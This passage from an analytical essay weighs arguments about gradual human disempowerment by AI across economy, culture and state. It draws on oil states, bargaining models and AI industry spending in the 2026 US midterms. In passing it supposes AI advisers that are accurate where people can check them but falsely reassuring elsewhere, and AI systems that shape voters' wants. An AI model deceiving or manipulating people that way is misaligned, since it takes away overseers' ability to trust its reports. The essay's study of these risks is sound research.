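Honest advisers could tell both leaders all of this and make cheating easier to detect. However, Davidson describes a problem with verification. To check that another country's AI will keep an agreement, an inspecting AI would need to see that AI's code and training data. The other country would refuse if it thought the inspector might pass on its secrets, and it couldn't rule this out without first inspecting the inspector. This could happen even if both sides were honest, because neither could prove it.

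Even if everyone can cooperate, loyal representation may not protect those who contribute least. Duvenaud compares people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely argue for them, but other people and organizations pursue their own growth, and the representatives gradually become a small, weak constituency. Companies keep offering more for the land, and the government taxes it. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell, and rent uses up the rest of their money. The monkeys need some way to keep the forest without outbidding everyone who wants it, such as property rights that a powerful government is willing to enforce, and better information about the property market would not give them that.

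### Which accounts survive

Honest advisers would prevent most of the whimper story, but this isn't really an argument against it, because Christiano was describing what might happen if people fail to solve intent alignment. Solving it would largely mean having advisers that are reliably helpful and honest. His story also gives a reason such advisers might be hard to build, since developers can't readily check advice about the distant future. An adviser could therefore be accurate about everything people can check and falsely reassuring about the rest.

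The production web, as Critch describes it, is largely an intent alignment failure, since its companies end up destroying their own shareholders. Critch is right that small compromises can accumulate, but an AI chief executive that doesn't clearly warn its board about this isn't serving the board well. The remaining danger is mostly between states, where leaders may understand the risk and still fail to reach an agreement they can verify. They may also follow AI advice that is honest but mistaken about the danger.

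The argument of Kulveit and colleagues holds up best, though in a weaker form. Kulveit maintains that the convincing versions don't require misalignment, if "aligned" means that AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. This is a lower standard than loyalty to each person whom the AI affects, so the dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. But Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about whether the people at the top would keep their power. Davidson thinks they would, and guesses that if alignment is solved, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

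Honest advisers therefore seem to make absolute disempowerment of everyone much less likely, because even selfish leaders would want to prevent it. The advisers do much less to stop most people from losing influence to a small elite, since the elite may understand what is happening and prefer it. The people losing influence would understand it too, but their advisers couldn't restore the bargaining power they had when others needed their work.

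## Whether culture can be lost while people keep wealth and votes

People could lose control of their culture while their incomes and elections carried on as before, or lose their bargaining power while their culture stayed entirely human. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state could each lose alignment with people independently, but they think trouble in one would spread to the others.

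For culture, "independently" could mean several things:

- The loss could begin without any economic or political loss.
- It could run to completion while people's economic and political power stayed intact.
- It could be enough to disempower people overall, even if nothing else went wrong.

There is already good evidence that a loss of culture could begin while people keep their wealth and votes. People who confide in a chatbot, or pick up opinions from a slanted writing assistant, still have their jobs and the right to vote. It is harder to establish that this loss would be enough to disempower people, or that their economic and political power would stay intact, and these two claims conflict. The more the loss affects how people vote and spend, the more likely it is to disempower them, and the less sense it makes to say that their economic and political power is intact.

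### Why trouble would spread

People usually expect these systems to keep one another in check, as when governments regulate companies and voters remove governments. In Section 5 of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this would protect people from AI.

One is that influence between the systems is neutral towards human values. The paper's appendix describes influence in six directions, and each can help or harm people. The table gives examples, some of which are not from the paper.

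| Direction of influence | Helping people | Harming people |
|---|---|---|
| Economy on culture | A company pays for a theatre | Advertising makes smoking look glamorous |
| Economy on the state | Officials support an industry that employs many voters | Companies lobby for weaker safety rules |
| State on the economy | Courts enforce contracts | A government seizes people's savings |
| State on culture | Schools teach children to read | Censors decide what newspapers can print |
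| Culture on the state | Voters demand cleaner air | Misinformation decides an election |
| Culture on the economy | Stigma keeps skilled people out of a harmful industry | Prejudice keeps people out of good jobs |

This is a reason not to rely on checks and balances, but it doesn't give a reason to expect a harmful outcome, because if influence is neutral, good influence can spread too. The paper's case that the overall effect would be bad for people therefore depends on its other reasons.

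Another reason is that using one system to protect people from another can make them dependent on the system that protects them. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, so nobody goes hungry. People would then rely on the government for money, and it would no longer depend on their taxes. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI by deciding what AI systems may say gains power over what its citizens hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government might not help either, because if AI has already changed what voters want, those wants would become law faster.

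Finally, the same incentives act on all three systems. AI companies oppose some regulation because it would reduce their profits. Countries race one another to develop AI. Some people with AI partners try to reduce the stigma of such relationships.

Shared incentives make it more likely that all three systems fail together. Suppose each system has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance of strong pressure to replace people. Under that pressure, each system independently has a 60% chance of failing, and without it none fails. Each system still has a 30% chance of failing overall, but the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.6³, or 10.8%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that three safeguards can give much less protection when the same pressure acts on all of them.

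### People keep their money and votes, but AI forms their wants

Imagine a country where everyone has a comfortable income and officials count every vote honestly, but AI systems largely determine what people want.

Companies have shaped what people want before, on a much smaller scale. When De Beers began advertising diamond engagement rings in Japan in 1967, fewer than 5% of brides-to-be received one. By 1981 about 60% did, according to the journalist Edward Jay Epstein. Japan grew richer and kept holding elections throughout. Customers could have refused to buy the rings, but that did little to restrain a company that had taught them to want one. Rising incomes probably explain part of the change, and a ring does little harm. The example shows that one custom can change greatly without any economic loss, but it doesn't show that a whole culture can.

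Controlling elections wouldn't require changing everyone's wants. Suppose AI systems can decide how a share f of voters will vote, and that a share y of the remaining voters support some law. If everyone votes, the law wins when:

f + (1 − f)y > 1/2

If 40% of the other voters support a law, AI has to control about 17% of the electorate to pass it. If only 10% support it, AI has to control more than 44%. A law that nearly everyone would see as a threat to their lives would therefore be much harder to pass than one that gave AI systems a little more authority.

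Buyers, unlike voters, don't need a majority to get what they want. If AI controlled what 44% of customers bought, the others could still pay for human novels and keep some novelists in business. Wealth therefore protects a dissenting minority better than votes do, unless the majority votes to tax or ban what the minority buys.

If AI came to form nearly everyone's political and economic wants, people would still own their money and cast their votes, but neither the money nor the votes would constrain anything. This would be enough for relative disempowerment. People would have lost control of the economy and the state as well as their culture, without any change in the law. A narrower cultural loss could be complete without this loss of control. If machines wrote every song and joke in a country whose people still argued about politics and voted as they saw fit, the country would have lost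 something valuable but wouldn't be disempowered.

Absolute disempowerment is less likely as long as companies need workers. If AI-made entertainment left people too tired or ill to work, their employers would lose money and their country would become weaker, so somebody powerful would have a reason to intervene. People who live on investments don't have this protection, even if they are just as rich as the workers, because nobody else loses much if they fall ill.

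People who keep their wealth might still lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that owning capital doesn't preserve power during very rapid growth. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but it lost power to entrepreneurs.

### Culture stays human, but nobody needs people

In the opposite case, people make their own culture, trust one another and agree that they want to stay in charge. But AI runs the companies and government offices, and neither needs people any more. Even a united public would find most of its usual methods weaker:

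- **Strikes** stop nothing if machines do the work.
- **Boycotts** would be devastating today, since consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP. They would matter much less to companies that mostly sold to other automated companies.
- **Refusing to pay taxes** has little effect on a government that gets its revenue from AI companies.
- **Protest** works partly because police and soldiers may refuse to attack a crowd. Automated forces might not refuse, and they could detect and break up a protest before it grew.
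- **Voting** works for as long as the people and machines that run the state carry out the result.

Elections could therefore be the last of these to fail. If the public unites while people still staff the army, it can pass laws on who may command automated forces and have some hope of enforcing them. If it unites ten years later, it might win the same vote but be unable to make those in power respect the result.

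Richard Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026) helps explain why people could lose influence before anyone openly defied them. He defines autonomy roughly as a person or group's ability to survive and pursue its plans without relying on others, even when they are hostile. He argues that economists tend to ask what is rational on the margin, whereas political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. For example, a tyrant who occasionally executes people for disloyalty can control everyone else, because people start punishing dissidents themselves to prove their loyalty.

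Ngo connects this to bargaining theory, where changing what each side would get without a deal can greatly change the deal. Suppose a government and its public produce 100 units of wealth by cooperating, and each would have 20 if cooperation broke down. In a standard model, each side gets its fallback plus half of the gain from cooperating. The gain is 60, so each gets 50. If automation raises the government's fallback to 70 and reduces the public's to 10, the gain falls to 20, so the government gets 80 and the public gets 20. The public loses more than half its share, however united it is, without either side resorting to strikes or military force.

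### What oil states suggest

The nearest existing test is the rentier state, which gets much of its income from a source such as oil and so depends less on taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as examples of governments becoming less responsive when they need people less.

Political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic, even after he adjusted for differences such as income. He suggested that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that comparisons between countries were misleading, because a country like Saudi Arabia might have been authoritarian even without oil. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases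 back to 1800, and found no general tendency for growing resource income to make a country less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil profits that had previously gone largely to foreign companies.

Even if Ross is right, much of the evidence is about oil helping autocracies survive, and it offers less support for the idea that oil destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the payment in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. This shows how people can become vulnerable when they depend on a state for income. But Alaskans could respond by electing a governor in 2018 who promised larger dividends, though he has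 mostly been unable to get the full amount through the legislature.

The Gulf monarchies suggest that being needed and having power are only loosely connected. In Qatar, migrants make up nearly 90% of the population and do most of the work. The economy would collapse without them, but they have no political power, perhaps because employers can replace individual migrants and send them home. Qatari citizens do far less of the work and have little control over their government either, but they receive generous benefits. So people whose work isn't needed can live very well, at least while their rulers want their loyalty.

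Oil states still need people as soldiers, police officers and officials, so they can't show what would happen if a government needed nobody. They do suggest that a country's institutions matter a lot when people's labour loses its value. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) takes a similar view of the distant future, arguing that writers who worry about the very long term make too little use of economics, political science and law, and that these fields tend to make bad futures look less likely. But it also says that liberal institutions would need updating, perhaps radically, to make room for new actors such as AI systems. Norway's experience supports the optimistic part of this argument but is less informative about institutions that AI had already taken over from the inside.

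### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 US elections offer some evidence of how far economic power can already influence politics and opinion. Much of the money spent on them went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

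Leading the Future, whose biggest donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. It and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive separately gave $1 million to the network.

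The two networks fought hardest over the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on AI safety, and groups that favour AI safety spent more to support him. Estimates of the total range from $21.3 million (Sledge's count of the two networks) to $27 million (Fortune, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also wanted AI regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher said he wouldn't take his cues from either side.

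After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. According to Sledge's analysis, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Among these races, Leading the Future spent the most to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

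Spending so much may even have backfired. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) says the spending made AI a more visible issue for voters. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped Democrats, who won control of Congress.

The money may still have had an effect. Many of the Republicans it supported might have lost anyway in a good year for Democrats, and one AI faction sometimes won. In Colorado, for instance, Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican who lost his seat. Some political spending also isn't meant to change voters' minds. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that cryptocurrency companies give relatively small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win, partly to reward their loyalty. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money,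 about $10 million in total, on safe seats. If the winners later vote in Congress to override state AI laws, the network could get what it wants without having persuaded many voters.

The ballot measures are better evidence of public opinion, because voters were deciding directly about data centres and party loyalty mattered less. They show culture influencing the state, and the state restraining the economy, as people hope these systems will. But the companies used conventional political spending and still needed workers, customers and building permits. The results are weak evidence of what would happen if the assistants voters consulted every day all favoured the companies, or if companies no longer needed anything voters could refuse them.

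### Attention, lost skills and firewalls

Voters can also lose control when AI changes what they pay attention to, even if it doesn't change what they want. Sahoo, who proposed the index of human influence over culture, argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) that AI systems built to hold attention will favour dramatic, short-term problems over slow, serious ones, and that governments will then direct their money and expertise accordingly.

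Suppose a government employs 20 engineers to inspect dams. Every summer a wildfire dominates the news, and the government moves five of them to emergency work. After four summers nobody is inspecting the dams. Voters want safe dams as much as ever, but they hear little about them, and soon the government has nobody who can tell them which dams are dangerous. It then makes sense to leave inspection to AI, and after a few decades people may lack the skills to question the AI's decisions. The values built into the system may also become outdated, with nobody left who can change them. People still vote, but they no longer control the important decisions.

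In Sahoo's simulations, people's ability to govern falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Adding registers for contesting AI decisions and guaranteeing attention to important problems delays this to 25 to 35 years. Nobody has measured how quickly governments lose such abilities, so these estimates are only as reliable as the simulations' assumptions. Governments also sometimes rebuild lost expertise after a disaster, because the disaster gives them a reason other than efficiency to invest in it.

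The midterms fit Sahoo's account in one respect. Voters reacted strongly to data centres, which are large and noisy and which people can blame for higher electricity bills. A ministry that lets an AI system draft its regulations gives voters nothing as visible to object to, so people could win nearly every vote on data centres and still give up most of their influence.

Sahoo proposes "system isolation firewalls" to stop harm from spreading. These include limits on moving money between sectors, restrictions on companies' political speech, and cultural institutions that neither companies nor politicians control. Protected budgets would keep long-term work going during emergencies, and people would have to deliberate over some decisions even if AI could decide faster.

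Restricting corporate political spending would reduce one harmful kind of influence without stopping voters from regulating companies. A complete separation would be worse, because it would also block corrections like the one voters made in 2026. Even restricting spending would be difficult in the United States, where the Supreme Court has protected companies' independent political spending since 2010.

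Ngo's essay suggests that letting groups own what they need could also protect culture. He argues that groups that can insulate themselves from commercial pressure, such as churches, universities and the Amish, have a disproportionate influence on society because they are free to try new ways of living. A community group that owns its hall can survive on very little income. But if the government taxes land by its market value, the group has to pay as much as a shop on the same site would, and it may have to close the hall. If an AI economy drove up the price of land, the same could happen wherever taxes or rents rose with it. Groups that withstood this could keep some culture human, although their independence would still depend on a state willing to enforce their property rights.

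### Taking culture out of the argument

If AI could do every job but did not make culture, choose what people read or keep anyone company, the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument would hardly change. Wages would still fall as machines replaced workers, leaving people with less to spend. Governments could still replace taxpayers, officials and soldiers with AI. Companies would still lobby, and some people would still depend on the government for income.

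The paper would have a weaker answer to the obvious objection that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply partly that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and make it harder for people to coordinate. Without these effects, the main obstacles would be lobbying, dependence and competition between countries. In some places, competition alone could be enough to keep people from stopping it.

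How much weaker the answer becomes depends on what replaces AI-made culture. Ordinary human culture already includes propaganda, party loyalty and distraction, and a divided public might fail to protect its influence even without AI-made culture. A well-informed and united public would have a much better chance of keeping its influence, particularly in an established democracy where people still staffed the army. In a dictatorship, even a united public might have few ways to act. Culture therefore seems to matter to the paper's argument mainly because it could prevent people from resisting a loss that has economic and political causes. Culture could also cause relative disempowerment by itself if AI came to form people's political wants.

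Removing culture alone can still give the wrong answer, because companies have other ways to win votes. Suppose they want a law that 60% of voters would oppose, so they need to control about 17% of the electorate. If AI companions could deliver 20% of voters and advertising a different 20%, the law would pass unless both were removed. If each could deliver only 10%, removing either would stop the law. The midterms suggest that conventional advertising can't yet deliver nearly that many votes for the AI industry. Nobody has run a comparable test on the assistants and companions people talk to every day.
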